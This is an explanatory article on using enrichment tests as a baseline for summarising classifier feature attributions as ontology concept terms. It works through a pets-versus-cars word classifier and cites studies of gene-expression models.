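# Enrichment analysis as a baseline for explaining classifier predictions with concept terms

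## From important features to concept terms

Enrichment analysis is a statistical method that summarises a list of items by the categories they belong to. A category is enriched when the list contains more of its members than expected by chance. Biologists use the method mainly on lists of genes. It also serves to explain the predictions of classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes, because the usual explanation of a prediction is a list of important features.

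That list consists of features, the model's input variables, and their names are often no help. Stepišnik Perdih, Lavrač and Škrlj (2021), in *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations*, give gene symbols as an example, because a specialist who does not know every gene by heart has to search the literature to understand the list. A named category such as "lipid metabolism", called a concept term, is easier to work with. The problem is how to get from important features to concept terms without misleading anyone. Researchers do this routinely. For example, *scCTM* (2026), a study of how the cells of a brain cancer change state, tested ten lists of 30 top genes against two libraries of biological terms. Several of the lists came from methods for explaining models.

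### A classifier of forum posts

The running example is an invented classifier that sorts forum posts into "pets" and "cars". Each of its 1,000 features records whether a particular word is present in a post, and its output is a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means "pets". The 50 words that matter most for "pets" include "collie", "hamster", "leash" and "vet". These 50 words form the selected set, the features to be summarised.

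The example uses those words because readers can see what they have in common without a statistical test, and so can use common sense to check the answer. They mostly couldn't do this for 50 gene symbols.

### How SHAP assigns credit to features

An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a prediction's attributions as a division of credit or blame among the inputs. The most common attributions are SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based them on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players.

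The calculation starts from a base value, the model's output before any features are revealed. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the output. The size of each move depends on the order. Suppose a post contains just two of the 1,000 words, "collie" and "leash", and its score is 0.5 with neither word revealed, 0.8 with "collie" alone, 0.7 with "leash" alone and 0.9 with both.

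| Order | "collie" adds | "leash" adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "collie" first | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "leash" first | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

SHAP takes the average over all orders. The two attributions add up to 0.4, exactly the distance from the base value of 0.5 to the prediction of 0.9. In general, for feature *i*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

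Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any set of features that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The term in brackets is the change in expected output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, it is always one half, as in the table. With 1,000 words, there are 2<sup>999</sup> sets for each word, so in practice software estimates the sum from a sample of them.

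Lundberg and Lee proved that, once *v* is fixed, no other additive attribution has three properties they considered desirable: attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof does not specify what it means for a feature to be unknown, and Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in the calculation. One option is to fill in the unknown features with values from other examples, known as the background sample in SHAP. Another is to infer their probable values from the known features. The two options agree only when the features are independent, which is not true of words. Under the second option, a word that the model ignores can get a nonzero attribution because it tends to appear next to a word that the model uses.

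With a background sample, a word can contribute to a text's explanation even when it is absent. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. If "engine" has a weight of −2 and occurs in 20% of posts, its absence from a post adds −2 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.4 towards "pets". So "engine" could rank among the top words for "pets". The running example avoids this by treating an unknown word as deleted from the post. The base value is then the score of a post with none of the 1,000 words, and absent words get zero.

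### From single predictions to a ranking

Each SHAP value applies to a single prediction, but the selected features must represent a whole class. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues take the examples of a class that the model classified correctly, average each feature's SHAP values over them, and sort the averages in descending order. They then lower a threshold until enough features lie above it. For the forum classifier, we similarly average each feature's SHAP values over the correctly classified "pets" posts and keep the top 50 features.

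*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) gives formulas for two ways of handling minus signs when averaging a feature's contributions. The first averages and then drops the sign, and the second drops the signs and then averages. Suppose "tank" adds 0.2 to the score in posts about fish and subtracts 0.2 in an equal number of other posts. The first option gives it 0 and the second gives it 0.2, which may well be enough to put it in the selected set. The second option is more common. SHAP's *bar plot* documentation uses it for overall importance, and Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues also used absolute values in their experiments. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) objects that a ranking by size alone omits the direction of an effect, its uncertainty and its stability. The forum classifier keeps the signs, so its selected set contains only words that, on balance, pushed posts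 towards "pets".

Averaging also favours common words. If "collie" adds 0.25 wherever it occurs but appears in only one of 100 "pets" posts, its average is 0.0025. If "dog" adds only 0.1 but appears in 40 of those posts, its average is 0.04.

All of this happens before any concept term is introduced, and it leaves considerable room for the selected set to vary. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A different method could therefore select a rather different 50 words.

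### Ontologies and annotations

An ontology is a network of concept terms linked by defined relations. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) explain in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* that the core of an ontology is a hierarchy from broad concepts to narrow ones. In their example, every professor is a researcher and every researcher is a person. Other relations, such as who supervises whom, link concepts across the hierarchy. They see the hierarchy as useful for explanation because it lets people choose how specific to be for a given audience.

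The standard resource for English words is WordNet, which a group at Princeton began in 1985. It gathers synonyms into sets, one for each meaning, and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives the chain canary, finch, passerine, bird, vertebrate, animal. Such noun chains rarely have more than a dozen levels.

An annotation is a recorded link between a feature and a concept term. For the forum classifier, it links a word to one of WordNet's synonym sets, and somebody has to choose which one. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, wrote that about 17% of words have more than one meaning, and that WordNet lists the alternatives without any means of choosing between them. In a classifier of pets and cars, "jaguar" and "beetle" could each mean an animal or a car. Worse, the feature is the word itself, so a single feature may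 carry both meanings across different posts.

The hierarchy also leaves out some of what people know about a word. WordNet places "cat" above both big cats and house cats, and Miller and colleagues point out that it does not record that "cat" usually means a pet. As a result, "mammal" is available as a term that covers the 50 words, but "pets", the most natural summary of them, may not be.

Most of the evidence on explaining classifiers this way comes from genes, for which the standard resource is the Gene Ontology (GO). *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms. About 25,700 of them are biological processes, such as DNA replication. The rest are molecular functions (what a gene's product does) and cellular components (where it does it). The same release holds 1,135,364 annotations backed by experiments. According to Gene Ontology's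 *Introduction to GO annotations*, each annotation records a gene product, a term, a reference and a code for the kind of evidence. In the mapping that Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues used, 19,412 genes had an average of 14.82 terms each.

### The ancestor rule

A feature annotated to a term also belongs to all of that term's ancestors. A canine is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, so annotating the word "collie" to "canine" also places it under "mammal" and "animal". Geneticists call this the True Path Rule, and *A Literature Review of Gene Function Prediction by Modeling Gene Ontology* adds that a gene that lacks a function cannot have any narrower version of it.

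Under this rule, terms higher in the hierarchy contain more features. The topmost term contains every annotated feature, so it is no use as a summary. In GO, a term can also have several parents. Gene Ontology gives the example of "hexose biosynthetic process", the making of a kind of sugar, whose parents are "hexose metabolic process" and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process". A gene that reaches the same ancestor by several routes counts there only once.

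The rule does not hold for every type of link. According to Gene Ontology's guide to relations, it holds for "is a" and "part of". For example, a protein located in the inner mitochondrial membrane is also located in a mitochondrion. The rule does not hold for "has part", because that link points from the whole to the part. Nor does it hold for "regulates", because a gene involved in regulating glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar, does not necessarily take part in glycolysis. Some tools follow "regulates" links anyway. The guide says this can be useful for enrichment analysis, as long as the user reads the resulting group as genes causally related to the term.

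Unlike positive annotations, which also apply to broader terms, negative annotations also apply to narrower ones. A record that a protein does *not* have kinase activity also rules out every narrower kind of kinase activity. A missing annotation does not rule anything out, because it may only mean that nobody has studied the question or entered the answer.

### Three ways to reach concept terms

Direct mapping, the simplest method, lists the terms annotated to the selected features, with no test or generalisation. This helps with genes because it replaces a symbol with a description of what the gene does, but the list gets long. At 14.82 terms per gene, 50 genes have about 740 annotations, though many will repeat the same term. For words, direct mapping adds almost nothing, because a word like "collie" maps to the term "collie".

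An enrichment test applies the ancestor rule and then compares each term's count with the number expected by chance. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 words fall under "mammal" and that 10 of those are in the selected set of 50. A random draw of 50 words would include two mammals on average, so mammals are overrepresented. Suppose also that 600 of the 1,000 words fall under "object", including 31 of the selected ones. "Object" covers three times as many selected words as "mammal", but a random draw would include 30 on average, so the term is uninformative about "pets" in particular. The test's formula determines how far a count must exceed the expected number before chance becomes a poor explanation.

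Ontology climbing starts from the directly mapped terms and replaces them with broader ones until a stopping rule applies. "Collie" and "hamster" move up separate branches and meet at "mammal". A natural rule is to stop just below any term that also covers words selected for "cars", which excludes "object" because it covers "engine". ReEx, the method of Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues, uses roughly this kind of rule. But a strict version is fragile. If "jaguar" is among the top words for "cars" and is annotated as the animal, the rule also excludes "mammal", and "collie" stops at "canine".

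A climb with this stopping rule uses only the words selected for each class. It can therefore arrive at a term so common among all 1,000 words that a random draw would also have produced it. The test also uses the 950 words that were not selected, because they determine what chance would produce.

### What a baseline is for

Climbing an ontology takes more machinery than counting, and whether the extra machinery is worth having depends on what the simpler method already achieves. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a baseline as a model used as a reference point for a typically more complex one, and as the minimum performance that a new model must reach to be useful. The same idea applies to methods of summarising features. (In writing on attributions "baseline" often means something else, the reference input against which a method measures a prediction. The forum classifier's empty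 post is a baseline in that sense only.)

The result of a comparison with a baseline can depend on the measure, so the measure needs to be stated. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues compared ReEx with direct mapping on a score that rises as terms become more general. They reasoned that a score below that of direct mapping would suggest that the algorithm was making terms more specific instead of broader. This is a sensible check that ReEx generalises, but it is easy to pass because direct mapping does not generalise at all. An enrichment test is a more demanding baseline because it can also return broad terms. It also takes little computation, and Aleksander and colleagues describe GO as already "the standard tool for enrichment analysis". Generality is also only one quality a reader might want in a summary. Another is faithfulness, the degree to which the terms reflect what the model uses,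 and a broader term can easily be less faithful.

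## How an enrichment test is calculated

An over-representation test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce at least the observed overlap between the selected set and the features under a concept term. In the forum example, ten of the 50 selected words name mammals, which is too clear a case to show what the test adds. From here on we will assume that only seven do, which is still well above the average of two for a random draw.

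### The over-representation test

The test starts from a null hypothesis, which is an account of chance that the data may contradict. Here the null hypothesis is that selection had nothing to do with being a mammal, so that every possible set of 50 words was equally likely. The number of mammals in the set, *X*, then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. The p-value is the probability of drawing *k* or more:

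$$p = P(X \ge k) = \sum_{x=k}^{\min(M,n)} \frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

*N* is the size of the comparison set, which contains every feature that could have been selected (1,000 words here). In practice, someone has to decide which features belong in it. *M* is the number of those features that fall under the term (40), *n* is the number of features selected (50), and *k* is the number of selected features that fall under the term (7). In each fraction, the numerator counts the ways to pick *x* mammals and fill the remaining places with non-mammals, and the denominator counts all possible sets of 50 words.

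| Selected mammals | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of this many or more (*p*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.0022 | 0.0027 |
| 10 | 0.0000094 | 0.000011 |

So about one random draw in 375 contains seven or more mammals. For "object", with 31 selected words where 30 are expected, *p* is about 0.44.

This calculation is called the one-sided Fisher exact test. It is one-sided because it tests only whether members of a term appear more often than expected by chance, not less often. The test is still routinely used. For example, *paraORA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula in software that tests many lists of genes against large libraries of gene sets, which are groups of genes that share a function or another property.

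A term's p-value depends on its size as well as on how strongly it is enriched, so a large term can have a small p-value even when its enrichment is weak. The selected set has 3.5 times as many mammals as expected. For a term that covers only four words, one of them selected, the ratio of observed to expected words is higher, at 5, but the p-value is 0.19 because one word could easily be selected by chance. Ranking terms by p-value therefore favours larger terms, while ranking them by the ratio favours very small ones.

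### Correcting for the number of terms

An enrichment analysis tests many terms, so a p-value of 0.0027 for "mammal" is weak evidence on its own. If the software tests 500 terms and none is truly enriched, we should still expect up to 500 × 0.0027 ≈ 1.3 of them to have a p-value that small.

One remedy is to limit the chance of reporting even one false finding. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed instead limiting the expected proportion of false findings among those reported, which they called the false discovery rate. The two criteria are equivalent when no term is truly enriched, but otherwise the false discovery rate criterion is more lenient.

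Their procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with its own threshold:

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

Here *q* is the false discovery rate that the user will accept, often 5%. The procedure finds the largest *i* that meets the condition and reports that term and every term with a smaller p-value. With 500 terms and a *q* of 5%, the thresholds are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and so on. If "mammal" has the smallest p-value of the 500, its threshold is 0.0001, and its p-value of 0.0027 is far too large to meet it.

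The procedure looks for the largest rank at which a term meets its threshold, so a term that misses its own threshold can still make the list if a term further down meets a later one. For "mammal", this could first happen at rank 27, where the threshold reaches 0.0027. "Mammal" is therefore not significant unless at least 26 other terms have p-values nearly as small.

Ten mammals would have passed easily. Seven would also have passed if the user had tested no more than 18 terms, since 0.05/18 is just above the p-value. So the size of the library matters a good deal. Wu and colleagues time their software on a library of 141,002 gene sets, for which the first threshold at 5% is about 0.00000035. Even ten mammals would fail with a library that size, unless enough other terms also had small p-values.

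### Ranked tests and the running sum

The cut-off of 50 words is also a choice. If the next 50 words in the ranking include just one more mammal, the top 100 contains eight where four are expected, and the p-value rises from 0.0027 to about 0.04. With a cut-off of 50, the test treats the first word the same as the fiftieth, and the fifty-first the same as the last. In a case study of a bone marrow disorder, Wu and colleagues' cut-offs kept 82 of 20,639 genes, so the test could only count the other 20,557 as unselected.

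A ranked enrichment test uses the whole ranking to check whether a term's features sit unusually high or low in it. The best-known is gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), which Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005) developed into its standard form in *Gene set enrichment analysis*. People also use the name for enrichment tests in general, but here it means only this method.

GSEA walks down the ranking from the top with a running sum that starts at zero. At each feature that belongs to the term, the sum goes up by that feature's share of the term's total score. At every other feature it goes down by a fixed amount. In symbols, after *i* features:

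$$R(i) = \sum_{\substack{j \le i \\ j \in T}} \frac{|a_j|}{\sum_{t \in T} |a_t|} \;-\; \sum_{\substack{j \le i \\ j \notin T}} \frac{1}{N-M}$$

*T* is the set of features under the term, and *a<sub>j</sub>* is the score of the feature at rank *j*. In the original use the score is a gene's correlation with a class, and for a classifier it can be an attribution. The enrichment score is the value of *R* that lies furthest from zero. A ranking of only eight words, three of them annotated as mammals, shows the steps:

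| Word | Attribution | Step | Running sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog (mammal) | 0.04 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| leash | 0.03 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| hamster (mammal) | 0.02 | +0.25 | **0.55** |
| vet | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| today | 0 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| road | −0.005 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| garage | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| jaguar (mammal) | −0.02 | +0.25 | 0 |

The enrichment score is 0.55, the value of the sum at "hamster". Subramanian and colleagues call the members up to that point, here "dog" and "hamster", the leading edge, and treat them as the core of the term that accounts for the signal. The leading edge is useful in a summary because it shows which words are behind the term's score. It also excludes "jaguar", which in this classifier mostly means a car.

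An earlier version of GSEA gave every gene in a set an equal step, so sets whose genes clustered in the middle of the ranking got high scores even though those genes had little to do with either class. Weighting the steps fixed this. In a comparison of male and female cells, it raised the p-value of a set of immune genes with no real connection to sex from 0.023 to 0.54.

### Where the p-value comes from

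The enrichment score has no simple formula for its p-value, so GSEA estimates the p-value by shuffling. The standard version shuffles the samples' class labels, ranks the genes again, and recalculates the score, usually 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as extreme as the real one, counting only those with the same sign. Shuffling the labels preserves any correlation between genes because each sample's gene values stay together.

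Shuffling the labels takes a lot of computation when the ranking is based on attributions. For the forum classifier, doing it properly would mean training a new classifier and recomputing its SHAP values 1,000 times. The usual shortcut, which studies of classifiers tend to use, is "preranked" GSEA. It keeps the ranking fixed and compares the term with random sets of features of the same size. Subramanian and colleagues included this option for small data sets but warned that it "is not strictly accurate", because it ignores correlation between genes and can produce false positives.

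With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001, which is too coarse for a threshold of 0.0001. GSEA addresses this by pooling scores across terms. It first divides each score by the average shuffled score for the same term, so that terms of different sizes are comparable. With 500 terms, this gives 500,000 shuffled scores. GSEA then estimates the false discovery rate by comparing how often shuffled and real scores exceed a given level.

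### Averages and ranks

Two simpler tests do without the running sum. Kim and Volsky (2005), in *PAGE*, compare the average score of a term's features with the average over all features:

$$Z = \frac{(\bar a_T - \mu)\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}$$

*ā<sub>T</sub>* is the average attribution of the term's *M* features, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation over all *N* features. Suppose the 1,000 words have a mean attribution of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the 40 mammal words average 0.004. Then *Z* = 0.004 × √40 / 0.01 ≈ 2.5, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.011 under the normal distribution. The test requires no shuffling, so it takes almost no time.

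The justification is the central limit theorem, by which averages of enough random draws are close to normally distributed even when the individual values are not. Kim and Volsky found that ten genes were enough for their data and set that as the minimum size of a term. They explained this low number by the fact that their data, changes in gene expression, were already fairly close to normal. Attributions may well be further from normal, since a few features can have large values while nearly all the rest are close to zero. A single mammal word with an attribution of 0.16 and 39 others at zero would also average 0.004, and the test result would be that mammals matter as a group. Anyone using PAGE on SHAP values should probably check again how large a term needs to be.

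Kim and Volsky also compared PAGE with the earlier version of GSEA on muscle samples from people with and without diabetes. Both methods ranked the same set of energy-producing genes first, but PAGE's p-value was about 10<sup>−11</sup> and GSEA's was 0.003. PAGE found seven sets significant and GSEA found one. Kim and Volsky attributed the difference to PAGE's greater sensitivity, which may be partly right. But PAGE's null hypothesis assumes that genes vary independently, which makes small p-values easier to get. *Gene Set Analysis* (2020) notes reports that PAGE has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that it also flags many sets it should not.

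The rank-sum test, also called the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney test, replaces the scores with their positions. Among 1,000 words the average position is 500.5, and under the null hypothesis the average position of a term's *M* words has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(N+1)(N-M)}{12M}}$$

For 40 mammals, the standard deviation of the average position is about 45 places. If their average position is 400, they are about 2.2 standard deviations above the middle, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.025. One extreme word cannot dominate this test, because moving a word from the bottom to the top shifts the average by only 25 places. But all moves of equal length count equally, so going from 600th to 400th matters as much as going from 201st to 1st, even though the attributions around the middle may all be close to zero and their order mostly noise. Words with exactly zero attribution are tied,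 and the formula then needs a correction.

### What changes without a cut-off

The main advantage of GSEA over an over-representation test is that it is better at detecting small shifts shared by many features. In the diabetes data, the energy-producing genes were on average only 20% less active in patients. Subramanian and colleagues detected this gene set with GSEA at a false discovery rate of 4%, whereas an over-representation test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.08 and a false discovery rate of 50%. This is a fair illustration, though it comes from the method's developers and from the data on which they first showed it working.

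Results may also be more stable for sets than for single items. Subramanian and colleagues compared two studies of lung cancer and found that their lists of the 100 genes most strongly linked to a poor outcome shared only 12 genes. But five of the eight significant gene sets in one study were identical or related to sets in the other. This is encouraging for attributions, because the top 50 words can vary a lot with the method. However, the lenient cut-off (a false discovery rate of 25%) and the loose standard for "related" both increase the apparent agreement between gene sets.

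With a ranked test, the result no longer describes the top features. A term can be significant because all 40 of its words rank slightly above the middle, even if none is in the top 50. This is misleading for finding what the model's most important words have in common, but not for finding whether a whole group of words carries weight. A ranked test also needs an attribution for every feature, while the over-representation test needs only the selected set and the comparison set.

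### Signed and absolute attributions

A ranking by signed attributions runs from the words that push posts most towards "pets" to those that push them most towards "cars", so a term's position shows which class it favours. A ranking by absolute size runs from the words that matter most to those that hardly matter, so a term's position shows how much it matters but not which class it favours.

The signed and absolute tests can disagree. If 20 mammal words each have an attribution of 0.02 and the other 20, such as "jaguar" and "mustang", each have −0.02, their signed average is zero. PAGE's *Z* is then also zero if the average over all words is zero. But if absolute attributions average 0.005 over all words, with a standard deviation of 0.0087, *Z* on the absolute values is about 11. The signed test correctly shows that mammal words do not favour either class overall, while the absolute test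 shows that the model uses them heavily. Biologists use absolute values for the same reason. *Short-term metabolic adjustments in Plasmodium falciparum counter hypoxanthine deprivation*, a study of the malaria parasite, applies a PAGE-style *Z* to the absolute size of each gene's change, so that the test can still detect a pathway in which some genes rise and others fall.

In *DeepDTF*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the signed version to explain a model that predicts whether a cancer cell line will be sensitive to a drug. The model uses molecular data on 782 cell lines and the structures of 256 drugs. The researchers calculate SHAP values for the "sensitive" output, combine each gene's signed values within a cancer type, rank the genes, and run preranked GSEA on the Hallmark collection of 50 curated gene sets. The pathways on the sensitive side include p53, which responds to DNA damage,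 and those on the resistant side include DNA repair. Zhao and colleagues describe the pathways as significantly enriched, but their discussion gives no p-values or false discovery rates, so it is hard to judge how strong the enrichment is.

A gene gets a positive SHAP value whenever its measured level raises the prediction, even if that level is low, so a positive score for the p53 pathway does not mean that high p53 activity makes a cell sensitive. Signed values can also cancel. In a linear model with independent features, for example, each gene's SHAP values average exactly zero over the background sample, because the gene's deviations from its mean sum to zero. The ranking is informative only for a group that differs from the background, which is a good reason to combine values within one cancer type, as Zhao and colleagues do, or within one class.

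### Rankings of the data and rankings of the model

*NaRnEA* (2023) notes that ranked tests in biology usually rank genes by how much each gene's expression differs between two states. Most of these tests do not involve a model. The equivalent for the forum posts would be to rank words by how much more often they occur in "pets" posts than in "cars" posts. That ranking would not depend on any classifier. If "puppy" is common in "pets" posts but the classifier ignores it because "dog" is enough to identify those posts, "puppy" ranks high even though it doesn't belong in an explanation of the model.

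Lomoio, Guzzi and Veltri (2026) ran GSEA on both kinds of ranking in *scHFBiMamba*. Their classifier takes the activity of 16,545 genes in a heart cell's nucleus and predicts the species, the cell type and the state of disease. They look for "differentially explained genes", whose SHAP values differ between diseased and healthy cells, following *Decoding heart failure subtypes with neural networks via differential explanation analysis* (Ruz Jurado, Rodriguez Morales and colleagues, 2025). For heart muscle cells in one type of human heart failure, they found 1,820 such genes and 3,576 whose expression differed. Only 769 genes were on both lists. Part of the gap is due to the lists using different filters, but one list is still a poor substitute for the other.

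Lomoio and colleagues then compared the significant terms with a curated list of heart failure keywords, using an F1 score. This score combines the share of reported terms that match a keyword with the share of keywords found, and a perfect match scores 1. The attribution-based rankings averaged 0.105 and the expression-based ones 0.053. On the 31 cases available to both, the averages were 0.112 and 0.051. These averages are low, and expression sometimes scored higher than attributions, as it did for the heart muscle cells just mentioned (0.310 against 0.091). The keywords represent what biologists know about heart failure, so a better match does not show that a ranking describes the classifier better.

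It is also not obvious what the attribution-based ranking contains. Lomoio and colleagues do not sort genes by SHAP value. They use

$$\operatorname{sign}(FC)\cdot\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{|FC|}{p_{\text{bin}}}+1\right)$$

*FC* is a fold change, a ratio between diseased and healthy cells, and *p*<sub>bin</sub> is 0.1 for genes with a significant difference and 1 for the rest. With a fold change of 2, a significant gene scores 1.32 and a non-significant one scores 0.48. The paper does not define *FC* for the attribution-based ranking. It is probably a ratio of attributions, and if so, the ranking describes how the model's use of each gene differs between diseased and healthy cells. If it is a ratio of expression levels, the sign and most of the size of each score come from the data, and the model affects the ranking only through *p*<sub>bin</sub>.

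## What the selected features are compared with

The p-value of 0.0027 for seven mammals depends on the comparison set, which most papers call the background (unrelated to SHAP's background sample). So far the comparison set has been the classifier's own 1,000 words. Many gene tools use a much larger set by default, such as every annotated gene in the genome. The equivalent for the forum classifier would be every word in a dictionary.

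Suppose the dictionary has 20,000 words, 100 of which name mammals. The selected set stays the same, and only *N* and *M* in the formula change.

| Mammals among the 50 selected words | *p* against the classifier's 1,000 words | *p* against the dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.00011 |
| 7 | 0.0027 | 0.000000005 |

For seven mammals, using the dictionary instead of the classifier's vocabulary as the comparison lowers the p-value by a factor of about 500,000. The row for two mammals is more worrying, because the p-value against the dictionary is below 0.05 even though there is nothing to explain: a random draw from the classifier's vocabulary contains two mammals on average.

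The vocabulary was rich in mammals before anyone trained a model, because its words came from posts about pets and cars. Mammals make up 0.5% of the dictionary, 4% of the vocabulary and 14% of the selected set, so their share of the selected set is 28 times their share of the dictionary. The choice of vocabulary accounts for a factor of 8, and only the remaining factor of 3.5 is related to the model. A test against the dictionary attributes the full factor of 28 to the model.

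The wrong comparison set can also hide a term. Suppose 10% of dictionary words name plants, but only 20 of the classifier's 1,000 words do, and five of those 20 are in the selected set. A random draw of the same size from the classifier's vocabulary would include one plant word on average, which gives a p-value of 0.002. A draw from the dictionary would include five on average, which gives a p-value of about 0.57.

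All the counts in the formula have to come from the same set. A user who corrects *N* to 1,000 but leaves *M* at the dictionary's 100 mammals gets a p-value of 0.23 for the seven selected mammals. The software by Wu and colleagues avoids this by removing genes outside the comparison set from each gene set before running the test. Less obviously, they found that their version of clusterProfiler, a popular package for the same test, drops selected genes that have no annotation in the library. This cut their two lists from 13 and 69 genes to 6 and 29, even though they had forced the package to keep the full comparison set. If 20 of the 50 forum words were dropped this way, the test would count seven mammals out of 30, and the p-value would fall from 0.0027 to 0.0001.

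### Which features belong in the set

A feature belongs in the comparison set if the model could have used it. The null hypothesis treats every set of 50 features as equally likely, but a word that is not an input cannot receive an attribution, so it cannot be selected. If the comparison set includes many such words, the null hypothesis is already false, and a small p-value may reflect only their inclusion.

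In *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) give a similar rule for experiments that measure gene activity. They recommend comparing the list with the genes that the experiment detected at a level where they could have made the list. The whole genome is far too large a set because most genes are inactive in any one tissue.

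Features that a filter removed before training are a harder case. Suppose the posts contain 8,000 different words and the developers kept the 1,000 most frequent. The model might well have used the other 7,000 if the filter had been different, but it never received them. The comparison should therefore exclude them if the question is what this model relies on.

A reasonable objection to comparing the selected features only with the words that passed the filter is that some filters already select words that distinguish the classes. If the developers had kept the 1,000 words whose frequency differed most between "pets" and "cars" posts, the filter itself would have picked out many names of mammals, and a test against those 1,000 words would not detect this. In an extreme case, the filter keeps 60 words and the model's top 50 come from those. A random draw of 50 would then contain, on average,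 five-sixths of any term's words among the 60, so almost no term could be significant, even though the filter and the model together had made a very specific selection.

The objection is right about the procedure as a whole, but it does not justify putting the removed words back into a test of the model. It is better to run two tests, one comparing the 1,000 words with the 8,000 to describe the filter, and one comparing the 50 with the 1,000 to describe the model. A single test of the 50 against the 8,000 cannot show whether the filter or the model produced a term.

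The rule also doesn't settle whether every feature that the model received belongs in the comparison set. In the forum example, a word gets an attribution of zero in any post that lacks it, so a word that never occurs in a "pets" post cannot be selected for "pets". If 200 of the 1,000 words never occur in a "pets" post and none of them is a mammal, excluding them leaves 800 words and raises the p-value for seven mammals from 0.0027 to 0.009. Excluding such words seems preferable when the selected set describes one class, because they could not have been selected. This choice makes much less difference than the choice between the vocabulary and the dictionary.

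### What a filter did to tests on tumour classifiers

In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) ran both kinds of test on real classifiers, which were logistic regressions that distinguish tumour samples from normal tissue by gene activity. A filter first kept the 1,000 genes whose activity varied most across samples, without using the tumour and normal labels.

Before using any model, Bensmail compared the 1,000 genes with the whole genome and found 184 significantly enriched terms. The term "extracellular region" covered 335 of the genes (p = 9 × 10<sup>−90</sup>), and "immunoglobulin complex", which concerns antibodies, covered 110 (p = 2 × 10<sup>−126</sup>). Bensmail's explanation is that a filter for variable genes favours those that differ strongly between tumour and normal tissue, and that tumours differ a lot in how many immune cells they contain. A random panel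 of 50 of these 1,000 genes would include five or six antibody genes on average.

Bensmail fitted 100 models for each of 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets. Within each split, the models differed only in how strongly their weights were penalised, and Bensmail divided them into a strongly and a weakly penalised group. The two groups were almost equally accurate but relied on partly different genes. Averaging the attributions within each group and taking the top 50 genes gave one panel per group, or 200 in total.

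| Genes tested | Comparison set | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 1,000 filtered genes | Whole genome | 184 significant terms |
| 200 panels of 50 genes | Whole genome | Every panel had significant terms |
| 200 panels of 50 genes | The 1,000 filtered genes | One panel had one significant term |

The genome-wide test found enriched terms for every panel. Some of these terms were already enriched in the filtered genes, and Bensmail does not count any of them as findings.

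The test found almost no enriched terms when it compared the panels with the 1,000 genes. This could mean that the panels have no common theme, or that the test is too weak to find one. To check, Bensmail planted groups of related genes in the panels and ran the test again. It easily detected 30 antibody genes in a panel of 50, with a p-value of about 10<sup>−14</sup>, but missed eight genes for keratinisation, the process that hardens skin cells. It correctly found nothing in a panel of 50 random genes from the 1,000. So the models' top genes probably do not share one dominant theme, but they could share several small ones that the test cannot detect. This check is useful and takes little effort, and it would be good to see it reported with null results more often.

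The weakness comes partly from the comparison set. When a term covers a third of the 1,000 genes, a random panel contains about 17 of its members, and even a panel made up entirely of members has only three times that number. Comparing against the whole genome would make the p-values smaller but would not show anything more about the models. Testing the full ranking is a better remedy.

Bensmail tried this too, with a version of Kim and Volsky's PAGE. Each gene's score was the difference in its average absolute attribution between strongly and weakly penalised models, so the test could detect terms that separated the two groups but not a theme that all the models shared. None of the 746 gene sets was significant in a majority of the 100 splits. The most frequent were two broad sets, for response to nutrient levels and for signalling within cells, each significant in 35 splits.

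A second case had no such filter. Bensmail rebuilt a published classifier that predicts whether a tumour will resist radiation and refitted it on 20 resamples of its 915 samples. The comparison set was all 22,835 measured genes, which gave the test a far better chance of finding significant terms. Even so, in ten of the refits the top 50 genes had no significant term, and no term appeared in more than two refits. The panel made by averaging over all 20 refits had none either. When Bensmail lengthened the lists to 500 genes, every refit had significant terms and one term appeared in all 20, but the recurring terms described broad, basic cell functions. A small comparison set therefore cannot explain the lack of terms in this case.

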